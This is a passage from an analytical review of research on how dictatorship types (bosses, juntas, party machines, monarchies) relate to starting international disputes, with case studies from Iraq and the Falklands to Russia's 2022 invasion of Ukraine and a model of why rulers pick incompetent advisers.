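Goemans also argues that Weeks explains disputes better than wars, because one state can start a dispute on its own, but a war requires two states to fight. War destroys lives and money, so there is usually a settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. A theory of war has to explain why the two sides did not reach one.

Suppose two states quarrel over land worth 100. The stronger one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The stronger state expects 50 from fighting (60 minus 10) and the weaker one 30 (40 minus 10), so both should accept any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. If the stronger state's ruler feels only 2 of the damage, he wants at least 58. If the war also brings him a private benefit of 15, he wants at least 73, which is more than the 70 the weaker state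 will give.

Weeks replied that her theory fits this model. A boss who bears little of the cost, gains privately from war or overestimates his chances narrows the range of possible deals, so bluffs and broken promises are more likely to end in war. Goemans adds that a boss's isolation may make his intentions harder for opponents to read. This is plausible for Iraq in 1990, but the case study was not designed to show whether war resulted from a narrow range of possible deals or from bad information.

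### Argentina's junta

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it claims as the Malvinas, on 2 April 1982. Three men ran its government: General Leopoldo Galtieri, who was also president, Admiral Jorge Anaya of the navy and Brigadier Basilio Lami Dozo of the air force. They had decided on 6 January, under strong pressure from Anaya, to go ahead with an invasion. Any of the three could object, and the army's senior generals could remove Galtieri.

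The junta expected Britain to protest and then accept the loss, but Britain sent a fleet, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Galtieri's fellow generals forced him out within days, whereas Saddam kept power for twelve years after losing Kuwait. This fits Weeks's claim that a junta can punish its leader for a defeat, although that risk did not stop Galtieri from going to war.

Weeks attributes the invasion to the officers' outlook. They thought diplomacy was useless and expected a successful operation to serve the interests of the armed forces. She argues that civilians would probably have gone to the United Nations, where many countries supported decolonisation. Civilians might also have stayed on South Georgia, another disputed island, and let Britain look like the aggressor. They would have paid more attention to British politics and less to the number of British troops nearby.

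Weisiger finds the junta's decision more reasonable than this suggests. In secret talks, Britain had said it was willing to give up the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and British officials were frustrated when they did not. Argentina therefore had reason to think that Britain cared little about the islands and that more talks would fail. Retaking them would also require Britain to land troops thousands of miles from home without a local base.

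Weeks agrees that the junta was not irrational. Leaders know so little before a war that they can find good reasons for very different policies, and she claims only that civilians with the same information would have been less likely to choose force. That is a sensible answer, but it makes her claim hard to test with a single case, because the historical record contains only the officers' decision.

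Argentina's dispute with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel offers a partial comparison. Weisiger asks why officers inclined towards force accepted a diplomatic process that led to an unfavourable settlement. But the same military government came close to attacking Chile in December 1978, before it agreed to let the pope mediate. The dispute shows that a junta could step back from a war it had been ready to start.

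#### Was Galtieri gambling for survival?

A common explanation is that the junta invaded to distract Argentines from a failing economy and unpopular military rule. Goemans proposes instead that Galtieri acted out of fear of his own colleagues. Anaya had supported his rise to the presidency on condition that the new government break the deadlock over the islands. If Galtieri delayed, he risked losing that support and then his office.

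Losing office could be dangerous for South American leaders. Goemans counted 121 who lost power between 1945 and 1982. About 60 percent left by a regular procedure, and roughly a tenth of those went into exile. Another 38 percent left irregularly, usually through a coup, and 76 percent of them, or about 35 leaders, suffered exile, prison or death. A Latin American general therefore had good reason to think about what would follow a coup.

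In her reply, Weeks accepts that Galtieri worried about Anaya, who in her theory was part of the audience that a junta's leader must satisfy. She disagrees that Galtieri made a desperate gamble to escape severe punishment. Members of the junta had wanted to take the islands before they came to power, and she found no sign that Galtieri thought the invasion was hopeless. Earlier leaders of Argentine juntas had generally not suffered severely after their colleagues deposed them. Galtieri went to prison only after democracy returned, and his sentence was for invading the islands.

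Weeks's argument is stronger, because Goemans's figures mix many kinds of regime, while the fates of earlier Argentine junta leaders are a better guide to what Galtieri could expect. McKoy also finds her case against the distraction theory convincing. But Goemans better explains why the war came in 1982, six years after the armed forces took power. The bargain with Anaya began only with Galtieri's presidency.

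On either account, the colleagues who could remove Galtieri pushed him towards war. Party officials who expected to gain from a war could push their leader the same way.

### Armies that civilians could not control

Japan is an even less typical junta, because civilians often led its government. In 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, provoked a war there against the orders of the prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō. He announced a policy of avoiding escalation, but field commanders ignored him, and the war ministry and the general staff supported them. Naval officers murdered a later prime minister in 1932, and about 1,400 army rebels killed several leading politicians in a failed coup in 1936.

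Japan had a civilian prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, when full-scale war with China began in 1937. Civilians who objected to the army's plans put their government and their lives at some risk. The army minister told the emperor that the fighting would be over in about a month, but it lasted eight years and grew into a war with the United States. Konoe resigned in 1941. General Tōjō Hideki lost the premiership in 1944 after a run of defeats, and the Allies hanged him in 1948.

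Weeks codes Japan as a machine in 1931 and a junta by 1937. Alexander Downes sees no good reason for the change, because there was no successful coup and the structure of government remained the same. Under the 1889 constitution, the armed forces answered only to the emperor. They could also bring down a cabinet by withdrawing the army or navy minister or refusing to name one, and did so several times.

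Downes therefore proposes a type missing from Weeks's scheme, in which civilian leaders face a powerful and independent army. Such leaders may lose office for opposing a war rather than for losing one, and officers can also start fighting without permission. He includes Germany before 1914. German diplomats wanted to keep Britain out of a European war, but civilians had almost no say in the army's plan to attack France through neutral Belgium, which was likely to bring Britain in.

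Egypt in 1967 was supposedly a strongman regime under Gamal Abdel Nasser. Drawing on the work of Risa Brooks, Downes describes a contest between Nasser and his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer sent troops into Sinai without consulting Nasser, and his intelligence services were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about Israel's army. It is still unclear who decided to close the Straits of Tiran, which Israel regarded as a cause for war. After the defeat, Nasser purged his military rivals. He was still in office when he died three years later, as the Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* notes. His survival fits Weeks's theory, but before the war he was not the secure and fully informed ruler it describes.

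Downes suspects that many civilian dictators face such armies. Soldiers carried out 260 of the 501 irregular removals of leaders for which researchers could identify the method, although juntas make up only about 14 percent of the dictatorship years that Weeks classified. These figures cannot show how many machines had unruly armies, because soldiers also overthrow democracies and strongmen.

Weeks concedes that her theory assumes machines have firm control over their armies. She classifies a regime by who can punish its leader, even if the leader is a civilian. By that rule, Japan was a junta in 1937, and Germany before 1914 may have been one too. She calls Egypt a hard case and leaves it to specialists.

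Her rule makes sense, but, as with the personalism index, knowing that a war happened can bias a researcher's judgment of who held power. Japan in 1931 shows the difficulty. Weeks classifies it as a machine, which would make its seizure of Manchuria an act of aggression by a machine, yet the civilians in Tokyo tried to stop the army and failed. To avoid this bias, a researcher would need to record who controlled the army before checking whether the country went to war.

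### North Vietnam and Khrushchev's Soviet Union

North Vietnam's leaders consulted widely before going to war. The party's politburo and larger central committee debated how far to support the revolt in South Vietnam. Le Duan, who led the party from 1960, wanted to act sooner and more aggressively than many of his colleagues. The central committee approved armed struggle in the South in 1959 and a larger war at the end of 1963.

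North Vietnam's leaders hoped to win before the United States sent large forces, and in 1968 they expected attacks on South Vietnam's cities to start a general uprising. Neither happened, but the leaders changed their strategy and won in 1975. Le Duan remained in office until he died in 1986. Weeks credits consultation for much of this success, and Weisiger finds her argument convincing. McKoy adds that Le Duan might have confronted South Vietnam earlier if his colleagues had not constrained him.

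North Vietnam is better evidence that collective leaders fight competently than that they avoid war. By Hanoi's later count, about 1.1 million fighters on its side died in winning the war. Debate also had limits. In 1967, the security police arrested dozens of officials and officers, many of them critics of Le Duan's policies. A politburo whose members share an ambitious goal may delay a war, plan it well and then accept enormous losses to win it.

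In May 1962, Khrushchev also had to persuade his colleagues in the Soviet party leadership to secretly place nuclear missiles in Cuba. The group approved the plan over the objection of Anastas Mikoyan, who kept his post, as few of Stalin's ministers could have expected to do. Khrushchev expected to have the missiles in place before he revealed them, but American aircraft found them in October, and he withdrew them with his colleagues' support. Those colleagues removed him two years later, and he became a "nonperson" within the Soviet Union (Fortune 2022), but he was not killed. Consulting them had not stopped him from taking the risk, though it may have made retreat easier, because the men who could punish him shared responsibility for the plan.

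Machines look more aggressive in the longer Soviet record. McKoy lists four Soviet invasions from Stalin to Gorbachev: Finland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Collective leaderships ordered the last three, although two of those were meant to keep control of Eastern Europe. The list leaves out Stalin's invasion of eastern Poland in 1939 and his occupation of the Baltic states in 1940, so it understates how aggressive the Soviet Union was under a boss.

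The Soviet war in Afghanistan remains a serious problem for Weeks's argument. She gives it little attention because the Soviets "interceded at the invitation of the Afghan government". McKoy replies that the Soviets engineered the invitation. A few men around the ailing Leonid Brezhnev chose to invade in December 1979, over the objections of the chief of the general staff, and the rest of the politburo endorsed the decision. The war lasted nine years and ended in failure, but Brezhnev's colleagues never removed him for it. A regime can therefore count as a machine even though a small circle makes its most important decisions and its leader escapes punishment.

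### Communists, monarchies and other missing cases

Both of Weeks's machine cases were communist, as were about 387 of the 627 machine country-years in her data after 1945. Weisiger suggests that ideology could explain some of their caution, because leaders who believe that history guarantees their victory have less reason to take risks. But his preliminary analysis found that the peaceful record of machines came mainly from non-communist regimes, such as those in Mexico, Kenya, Tanzania and Malaysia. This strengthens the statistical case for party rule as the explanation, but Weeks's case studies leave out the regimes that contribute most to her result.

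Her four types cover 2,053 country-years but leave out many dictatorships. Weisiger counts another 1,475 country-years of new or unstable regimes and 1,446 of other stable ones, including the Persian Gulf monarchies, Iran since 1979 and France in the 1960s, which was only marginally democratic by the measure used. Most of these other stable regimes are missing only because Geddes's data omit them.

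Some of these countries look like machines. Iran's clerics can hold its leaders to account, and in 1995 Qatar's crown prince deposed his father. Adding such countries could weaken or strengthen the finding that machines are as peaceful as democracies. Weeks agreed that researchers should check this, and expected new data from Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz to make that possible.

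## Regime or circumstances: the tests of 2014 to 2021

In 2014, Geddes, Wright and Frantz published new data that included monarchies and many other regimes missing from Weeks's classification. Researchers used the data to ask whether regime type causes conflict or only accompanies it. A revolution or a contested border might produce both a dictator and a war. Or the war might come first and give a leader the chance to get rid of his rivals.

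### Revolutions

Governments that come to power through revolution often fight other states. Many scholars had looked for the reason in international politics, for example in neighbours' fear that the revolution would spread. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, looked instead at the governments that revolutions produce. Earlier research had shown that revolutions tend to bring to power aggressive leaders who want to change the existing order and accept high risks. Colgan and Weeks showed that revolutions also frequently lead to personalist dictatorships, where nobody can restrain such a leader.

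They compare revolutions with each other. If revolution alone caused the conflict, a revolution that ended in party rule should lead to as much conflict as one that ended in one-man rule. Statisticians test this with an interaction, which lets the effect of one condition depend on another. The table illustrates this with invented numbers of conflicts per 100 country-years.

| | Personalist regime | Other government |
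|---|---|---|
| No recent revolution | 3 | 2 |
| Recent revolution | 9 | 3 |

In this example, a revolution adds six conflicts if it produces a personalist regime and one if it doesn't. Revolution also changes the share of governments that are personalist. If 20 percent of ordinary governments and 60 percent of revolutionary ones are personalist, ordinary governments average 2.2 conflicts and revolutionary ones 6.6. If revolutions had left the share at 20 percent, the revolutionary average would have been 4.2, so more than half of the gap comes from the extra personalist regimes.

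In the real data, Colgan and Weeks found that revolutions that produced personalist dictatorships were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than revolutions that produced other kinds of government.

Libya and Nicaragua illustrate the two outcomes. Muammar Gaddafi overthrew Libya's king in 1969 and gathered power in his own hands. He fought a short border war with Egypt in 1977, sent troops to help Idi Amin in 1979 and intervened repeatedly in Chad, where he suffered a crushing defeat in 1987. He then ruled for another 24 years. Nicaragua's Sandinistas, who took power in 1979, governed through a directorate of nine. They also sent troops into Honduras, but to chase American-backed rebels who had bases there.

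The comparison makes it harder to attribute the link between personal rule and conflict to revolution alone. But it does not separate the effect of the regime from that of the leader's character, since the revolutionary who defeats all his comrades may be the most ruthless of them.

### Dangerous borders

Pakistan has disputed Kashmir with India since 1947. Generals have ruled the country for more than thirty years in total, and one of them, Ayub Khan, sent fighters into Indian-held Kashmir in 1965. Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir again in 1999, near Kargil, in an operation the army planned while Pakistan had an elected prime minister. The quarrel over Kashmir may explain both why the army is so powerful and why Pakistan keeps starting disputes.

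Kim suspected that this was true of military regimes in general. Like Gibler, he argued that a country with a contested border builds a large army, which is then well placed to seize power. The government could guard against a coup by weakening the army, but that would leave the country exposed to a dangerous neighbour.

Kim first tested whether territorial rivalries are associated with military rule. He used two lists of rivals. The first includes pairs of states that had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. The second uses leaders' statements and historical accounts to identify states that saw each other as threatening competitors. Juntas were about three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival on the first list, and about twice as likely on the second. Rivalries over other matters made no clear difference. Territorial rivalries had no systematic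 relationship with machines, bosses or strongmen.

He then repeated the comparison of who starts disputes, using 849,862 directed dyad-years from 1946 to 2000. The table converts his estimates into odds relative to democracies.

| | Usual controls | Adding territorial rivalries | Adding a baseline for each pair of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Machine | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.59 |
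| Junta | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Strongman | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.64 |
| Boss | 2.54 | 2.74 | 3.35 |

#### Juntas and machines

With the usual controls, a junta's odds of starting a dispute were 46 percent higher than a machine's, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. When Kim also controlled for territorial rivalries, the gap shrank to 26 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size 19 percent of the time, which is too often to rule it out.

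More than half of the gap remains, so "disappears" would be too strong a word on this evidence alone. In the last column, juntas have lower odds than machines, which weakens the case against juntas further. Kim produced that column with random effects, which give each pair of states its own baseline but, unlike fixed effects, keep pairs that never had a dispute. Random effects assume that the baselines are unrelated to regime type. Kim doubts this, so he also used fixed effects and got similar results. With a baseline for each pair, juntas were no more aggressive than machines even before he added the rivalries. Something about the pairs of states other than the rivalries he measured therefore also matters.

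Rivalry made more difference than any regime type. In the middle column, a state had about eight times the usual odds of starting a dispute with a country that was its territorial rival on both lists. This result is partly circular, because a pair gets onto the first list by having disputes. Controlling for the list therefore removes some of the behaviour the study is meant to explain. Kim also concedes that he takes rivalries as given, although a general might start one to strengthen his hold on power. If generals often did so, his method would understate their aggression.

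Kim has a partial answer. When he did not control for territorial rivalries, juntas and strongmen started more territorial disputes than machines did, but no more disputes of other kinds. If officers were simply fonder of force, these regimes should have started more of both. A defender of Weeks could reply that officers worry most about territory, so their outlook would show there first. But Kim also found that controlling for territorial rivalries reduced or removed the gap between juntas and machines in territorial disputes, as his explanation predicts.

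His classification is also open to question. He counts a regime as a junta if the army shared power with a party, even where one leader also dominated. Egypt under Nasser and Paraguay under Alfredo Stroessner therefore count as juntas, and the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras counts as a war between two juntas. But Kim tried several other classifications, including one that used Weeks's personalism index, and found military rulers no more aggressive than civilian ones under any of them. He found the same when he counted only disputes in which a state used force, and when he used a separate list of international crises.

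#### Bosses and monarchs

Bosses look worse the more Kim allows for circumstances. Their odds of starting a dispute are about twice those of machines in all three columns. Dangerous borders explain this poorly, because bosses were no more likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals. Bosses also stood out mainly in disputes about matters other than territory, where a government can more often choose whether to pick a quarrel.

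The results give less support to Weeks's claim that machines are as peaceful as democracies. In the last column, a machine's odds of starting a dispute are 59 percent higher than a democracy's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, Kim's machines include party regimes in which one leader had gained much of the power, and Weeks's index would classify some of those as bosses. When Kim counted the disputes each country started in a year, without separating them by target, machines did not differ significantly from democracies.

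Monarchies started the fewest disputes. Debs and Goemans had expected them to be warlike, because deposed monarchs often die or go to prison. Kim suggests that royal families keep the peace among themselves by sharing power in councils, which would make many monarchies resemble machines. A simpler reason for some of them may be that several of the Gulf monarchies are small and have relied on British or American protection, so they have had little chance to attack anyone.

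### When the war comes first

Kim Il Sung invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. He led North Korea's government and ruling party, but his power was not yet unchecked. Other senior communists had their own followings, built during years in the Soviet Union, while fighting beside Mao's army in China, or in the southern underground. He also needed Stalin's approval for the invasion. By October his army had collapsed and he had lost his capital, and only China's entry into the war saved him.

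The disastrous war helped make Kim Il Sung a dictator whom nobody could remove. In December he purged Mu Chong, a general who had served with the Chinese communists and was a possible rival, and blamed him for the loss of Pyongyang. More purges followed. Pak Hon-yong, who led the communists from the South, was arrested in 1953 and later executed. In 1956 a group of officials tried to curb Kim's power at a party meeting and failed.

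Geddes's original method labels a regime by its later, more stable period. A researcher who applied it to North Korea and judged that period personalist would count the invasion of 1950 as the act of a personalist regime, even though the leader gained much of his personal power after the invasion, and partly because of it. This error would add a war to the record of personalist regimes and might remove one from the record of machines.

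Fixed effects can't correct this, because North Korea has had the same regime label since 1948, so its behavior can't be compared across regime types.

#### A score for every year

Joseph Wright responded by measuring personal power separately in each year. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021), he used data he had helped collect on 280 regimes from 1946 to 2010, covering 4,591 country-years, or an average of about 16 per regime. Experts answered questions about each year, such as whether the dictator controlled appointments to high office, promoted officers for their loyalty, created his own armed force, or jailed and killed officers without a fair trial.

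Weeks's index gives every question the same weight. Wright treats personal power as a hidden quantity that makes each "yes" more or less likely, much as ability makes a pupil more or less likely to answer an exam question correctly. A common model of this kind sets the chance of a "yes" at:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the leader's power, *b* is the level of power above which a "yes" is more likely than not, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak leaders from strong ones. If *a* is 2 and the question is easy, with *b* at −1, a leader whose power is 0 has an 88 percent chance of a "yes" and one whose power is 1 has a 98 percent chance, so the answer barely distinguishes them. On a hard question, with *b* at 1, the chances are 12 and 50 percent. The model estimates each leader's power in each year from the whole pattern of answers.

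Wright found that his scores for how much power a leader holds were unrelated to the usual measures of democracy, so two equally undemocratic countries can differ greatly in their leaders' power. He also found that his scores contained information about changes over time that existing classifications lacked.

He then used the scores to study who starts conflicts, which Weeks had studied with an index that stayed the same for a regime's whole existence. With yearly scores, a researcher can separate differences between regimes from changes within one regime, which a fixed index combines. Suppose one dictator scores 0.8 throughout his rule and starts four disputes a decade, while another rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and starts one dispute a decade both before and after. The dictator with more personal power starts more disputes, but the second dictator did not start more after gaining power. If personal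 power mattered only as a difference between regimes, a neighbour would have no reason to worry when a party leader pushed his colleagues aside, as Xi Jinping has done in China without changing the country's usual regime label.

Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that leaders in many kinds of regime, not only those classed as personalist, accumulate power in small steps, and that fixed labels hide these changes.

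#### What yearly scores cannot settle

North Korea also shows the limits of Wright's solution. The invasion and the first purge both happened in 1950, so a score for the whole year would still mix up cause and effect. Researchers can avoid this by using the previous year's score, as Kim did with his regime types.

Saddam Hussein is a harder case. He took over Iraq's presidency in July 1979, had dozens of party officials arrested within days and invaded Iran in September 1980. The purge came before the war, as Weeks's theory requires, so the war did not cause the purge. But the Iranian revolution came before both, and Saddam's fear that it would spread to Iraq could have led him both to purge his party and to attack Iran.

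Civil war may also cause both personal rule and disputes with other countries. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of civil conflict is a temporary shock that changes what the people around a dictator want and can do, allowing him to take power from them. Civil wars also cause trouble with neighbours, because rebels flee across borders and governments pursue them. Amin's invasion of Tanzania began that way. If both effects are common, a study that ignored rebellions would wrongly attribute to personal rule some of the disputes they caused. It is uncertain how common the first effect is, because other evidence suggests that dictators gain power quickly after failed coups but not after civil wars break out.

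### Strong parties and lasting agreements

Most of this work is about what happens when nobody can restrain a leader. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, asked what a strong party adds, and stressed trust where Weeks had stressed the fear of punishment. In a party dictatorship, officials worry that the leader will use the next crisis to strip them of power, and the leader worries that they will remove him. Rules about promotions, meetings and succession reassure them both. The rules also make policy slow to change, so another government can expect an agreement to outlast the leader and has more reason to settle a quarrel before either country sends troops.

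Perry built two indexes from the yearly expert ratings of V-Dem, a large research project on political institutions. The first measures party strength by combining five features, including permanent local branches and the party's control over who gets promoted. The second measures the legislature's power over the leader, including whether it can remove him. Perry divided autocracies into thirds on each index and compared pairs of states between 1945 and 2010.

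Two autocracies with strong parties had 44 percent lower odds of a dispute than mixed pairs. The odds were 54 percent lower for two autocracies with strong legislatures and about 52 percent lower for two democracies. These figures seem to show an authoritarian peace almost as strong as the democratic one, and they are close to the 2002 estimate for two single-party regimes.

The party result depends on the comparison group, however. Perry's mixed pairs included democracies facing autocracies with strong parties, which had unusually many disputes. When he put these combinations in separate groups, the remaining mixed pairs looked more peaceful, and the estimated reduction in the odds of a dispute for pairs with two strong parties fell to 26 percent. That estimate is no longer statistically significant, and the true figure could be anything from about 54 percent lower odds to 19 percent higher.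 The reduction for two democracies also shrank, from 52 to 38 percent, but remained significant.

The legislature index has a different weakness. Pairs with two weak legislatures had 45 percent lower odds of a dispute than mixed pairs. This estimate is less certain than the one for strong legislatures, but if it is right, similar institutions might matter as much as strong ones. A third index, which combined respect for the constitution with freedom from bribery, showed no benefit for the highest-scoring pairs but a large one for those in the middle, which Perry's theory does not predict.

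The odds of a dispute were 61 percent higher between a democracy and an autocracy with a strong party than in other mixed pairs. Perry attributes this to democracies' distrust of such regimes. But when he separated disputes by which side started them, the increase was clear only for those started by the party regime, where the odds nearly doubled. He found no reliable difference between how often democracies started disputes with party regimes and with other autocracies. Their distrust might still have prevented a settlement, but the data do not show it. The results do suggest that a strong party does little to stop an autocracy from starting disputes with democracies.

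Perry's opening example also gives his argument little support. He contrasts the Sino-Soviet fighting of the 1960s with the border settlement that Russia and China reached in 2004. Communist parties governed both countries in the 1960s, but by 2004 Russia was led by Vladimir Putin, whose regime most scholars class as personalist.

### Which findings hold up best

The difference between bosses and machines has survived more tests than any other. A boss's odds of starting a dispute were higher than a machine's in Weeks's main model, in her model with fixed effects, and in Kim's models with and without controls for rivalries. Neither revolutions nor dangerous borders can easily explain the difference. The remaining doubts are that a war can create a boss and that an aggressive man may be more likely to become one.

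The finding about revolutions comes next. It supports the same conclusion and compares governments with a similar origin, but there have been far fewer revolutions than dictatorships. The peaceful record of monarchies is consistent across Kim's models, though nobody has shown whether family councils or foreign protectors explain it.

The claim that machines are as peaceful as democracies is less certain, though they may still be less aggressive than bosses. Weeks's results support the claim, but Kim's contradict it once each pair of states has its own baseline, and Perry's suggest that strong party regimes are quite willing to challenge democracies.

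Kim's results also weaken the claim that strongmen are more dangerous than machines. A strongman's odds were 3.7 times a machine's in Weeks's main model, but about the same as a machine's in Kim's last column. Personal power therefore seems to matter more among civilians than among soldiers, and one of Weeks's models had already given some sign of this. Her explanation was that a strongman's colleagues would have favoured war anyway, but that is hard to maintain if juntas are no more aggressive than machines.

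Of the claims about single regimes, the claim that juntas are especially aggressive has held up worst, because it depends on ignoring where they governed. The finding that party regimes are peaceful toward one another is about as fragile. It appeared in 2002 and in Perry's first model, but lost its statistical support when he changed the comparison group.

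## Ukraine, China and the newer studies, 2022 to 2026

None of the statistical studies had covered Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Weeks's data end in 1999 and Kim's in 2000, when Vladimir Putin had just come to power. Neither scholar could have fitted a theory to this war, so it is a fairer test of their ideas than the invasions of Kuwait and the Falklands, which Weeks already knew about.

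### A warning before the invasion

Casey and Gunitsky (2022), in *The Bully in the Bubble*, applied the research to Russia twenty days before the invasion. They argued that Russia had become increasingly personalist, with a leader who faced few checks, would be hard to punish for a failed foreign policy, and chose advisers too frightened to bring him bad news. Intelligence reports suggested that Putin had not yet decided whether to invade, and Casey and Gunitsky did not predict that he would. They wrote that if he miscalculated and launched a major invasion, the personalist features of his regime would probably be the reason.

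If Putin had not invaded Ukraine, nobody could have called this forecast wrong. But it included a claim about how he would decide, which later evidence can confirm or contradict.

### How Putin decided

Some CIA analysts later concluded that Putin had probably decided in the first half of 2020 to invade Ukraine, according to *THE PHONE CALL* (Taipei Times, 2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews. In those months he changed the constitution so he could stay in power after 2024, then spent the pandemic in isolation, reading Russian history. The Intercept (2022) reported that he had sidelined his foreign policy advisers and decided largely on his own.

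The CIA estimated that only a handful of officials outside the armed forces knew the details of the invasion plan until very late. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov did not, and neither did Dmitry Kozak, who handled Putin's negotiations with Ukraine. The journalist Farida Rustamova, whose reporting UnHerd summarised, wrote that the decision also surprised the foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin. The BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* relates a conflicting finding by researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, that Naryshkin had asked Putin to delay the invasion and Putin had refused.

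Putin also kept the plan from much of the army. Even deputy chiefs of the General Staff learned of it only days in advance, according to a RUSI report that The Insider describes. The secrecy helped Russia achieve a twelve-to-one advantage in forces north of Kyiv, but it also kept people from checking the plan. In passages EA WorldView quotes, the researchers found no sign that any planner had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong.

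On 21 February 2022, Putin called his security council together on television and made its members endorse his policy one by one. Naryshkin stammered through his answer. Off camera, Kozak, who still did not know how large the operation would be, told Putin that invading Ukraine would be a disaster. Anastas Mikoyan had objected in much the same way to Khrushchev's plan to put missiles in Cuba in 1962, but Khrushchev, unlike Putin, needed his colleagues' approval. Three days into the war, Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a higher state of alert on camera. His defence minister and chief of staff looked surprised, according to CISAC's *The World's Most Dangerous Man*.

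### What Putin's advisers told him

Moscow expected only about 10 percent of Ukrainians to resist, according to Russian estimates that a Western intelligence service obtained. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had evidence that many more might. It commissioned surveys across Ukraine in February 2022, which Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds analysed in RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*. Only 27 percent of respondents trusted the presidency and 11 percent the parliament, but 68 percent supported the army and 51 percent thought it could repel an invasion. Forty percent said they would not defend the country, which left up to 60 percent who might.

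The surveys therefore did not justify the estimate of 10 percent. The planners seem to have paid more attention to Ukrainians' contempt for politicians than to their trust in the army. Russia's spies made matters worse by telling their superiors that a network of agents in Ukraine would help the invaders. RUSI's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) attributes such reports to a habit of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors.

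Elected governments misjudged the war too. American and British intelligence agencies predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall within weeks, partly because they relied on Russia's estimates of its own strength. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed their warnings for months. One senior Ukrainian official recalled that his colleagues had doubts but "decided that the safest thing was to agree with the president".

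People around a democratic leader can also keep quiet, but the people around Zelensky could argue with him more safely. Two days before the invasion, his army commander and defence minister pressed for martial law in front of the whole security council, and they kept their jobs after losing the argument.

Putin may still be avoiding unwelcome messages. In August 2026 the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, travelled to Moscow to urge a quick end to the war, arguing that Russia's position was getting worse. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026) reports that Putin had set aside time for him but cancelled after hearing what he planned to say. The report relies on one anonymous source. By its account, someone had already told Putin the message, so he may have refused the meeting as a bargaining tactic.

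### Why a ruler might prefer worse advisers

In 1998 Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which repression hides discontent from a ruler and so makes him less secure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the idea. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) links repression and ignorance differently. In its model, a rational ruler who has repressed his opponents chooses to appoint less competent advisers.

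The ruler faces a rival and does not know whether he is vulnerable. He can take a costly precaution that is certain to keep him in power, or he can save the money and fall if he is vulnerable. An adviser looks for signs of danger and reports to the ruler. A competent adviser reads the signs correctly more often, so he also knows when the rival is likely to win and when he would gain from treason.

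Let *q* be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable and *θ* the chance that the adviser reads the signs correctly. The adviser earns a wage *w* if he is loyal and suffers a punishment *π* if he lies and the ruler survives. An adviser who sees signs of danger will tell the ruler that all is well if the rival offers him a reward larger than:

*w* + (*w* + *π*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)

This amount is smaller for better advisers. In the table's example, *q* is 20 percent, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. The rival's offers average 1.5, and large offers are rarer than small ones.

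| | Expert | Mediocre adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reading the signs correctly | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that the danger is real when he sees signs of it | 83% | 50% |
| Reward needed to make him lie | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Chance that the rival offers more than that | 25% | 2% |
| Ruler's chance of losing power | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Chance that the ruler takes the precaution | 17% | 31% |

The ruler is safer with the mediocre adviser but takes the precaution nearly twice as often. Suppose the precaution does him 10 units of harm and losing power would do him 70. His expected harm is 5.8 with the expert and 6.1 with the mediocre adviser, so he appoints the expert. If he expects his successor to kill him, and losing power would therefore do him 120 units of harm, his expected harm is 8.7 with the expert and 8.3 with the mediocre adviser, so he appoints the mediocre adviser.

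Repression makes losing power more dangerous. After each struggle for power, the winner either spares the loser or represses him, for instance by killing him. A dead rival cannot return, so the ruler may go unchallenged for a time. But killing one opponent shows that he might kill others, so if he falls, the next ruler will not want to risk his return. He knows this, so he has nothing to gain from mercy and keeps repressing his opponents. He also chooses loyalty over competence, because defeat would now mean his death.

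Egorov and Sonin find that this repressive pattern can always persist, because a ruler who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to spare anyone. Under some conditions a milder pattern is also possible, in which rivals spare each other and rulers can risk having good advisers. The milder pattern is easier to sustain when repression works badly and when the punishment for losing is severe, since both give a ruler who has not killed rivals more reason not to start. Nineteenth-century Mexico came close to this pattern, with 17 of its 54 leaders holding office more than once.

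A council can let the ruler risk appointing more competent advisers, because if two advisers must both lie for a plot to succeed, each is less confident of gaining from treason. This may give a machine another advantage over a boss, besides its power to punish the leader. But the council's quality also falls when the ruler has more to lose.

Egorov and Sonin's model accounts for Putin's decline better than a fixed regime label does. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov says Putin's first-term economic policies were relatively sound and blames the later deterioration on his growing need to hold on to power. Valenzuela Correa and Smith also expect long-serving dictators to be dangerous, but because they are secure enough to survive a failure, not because they fear one as Egorov and Sonin's ruler does.

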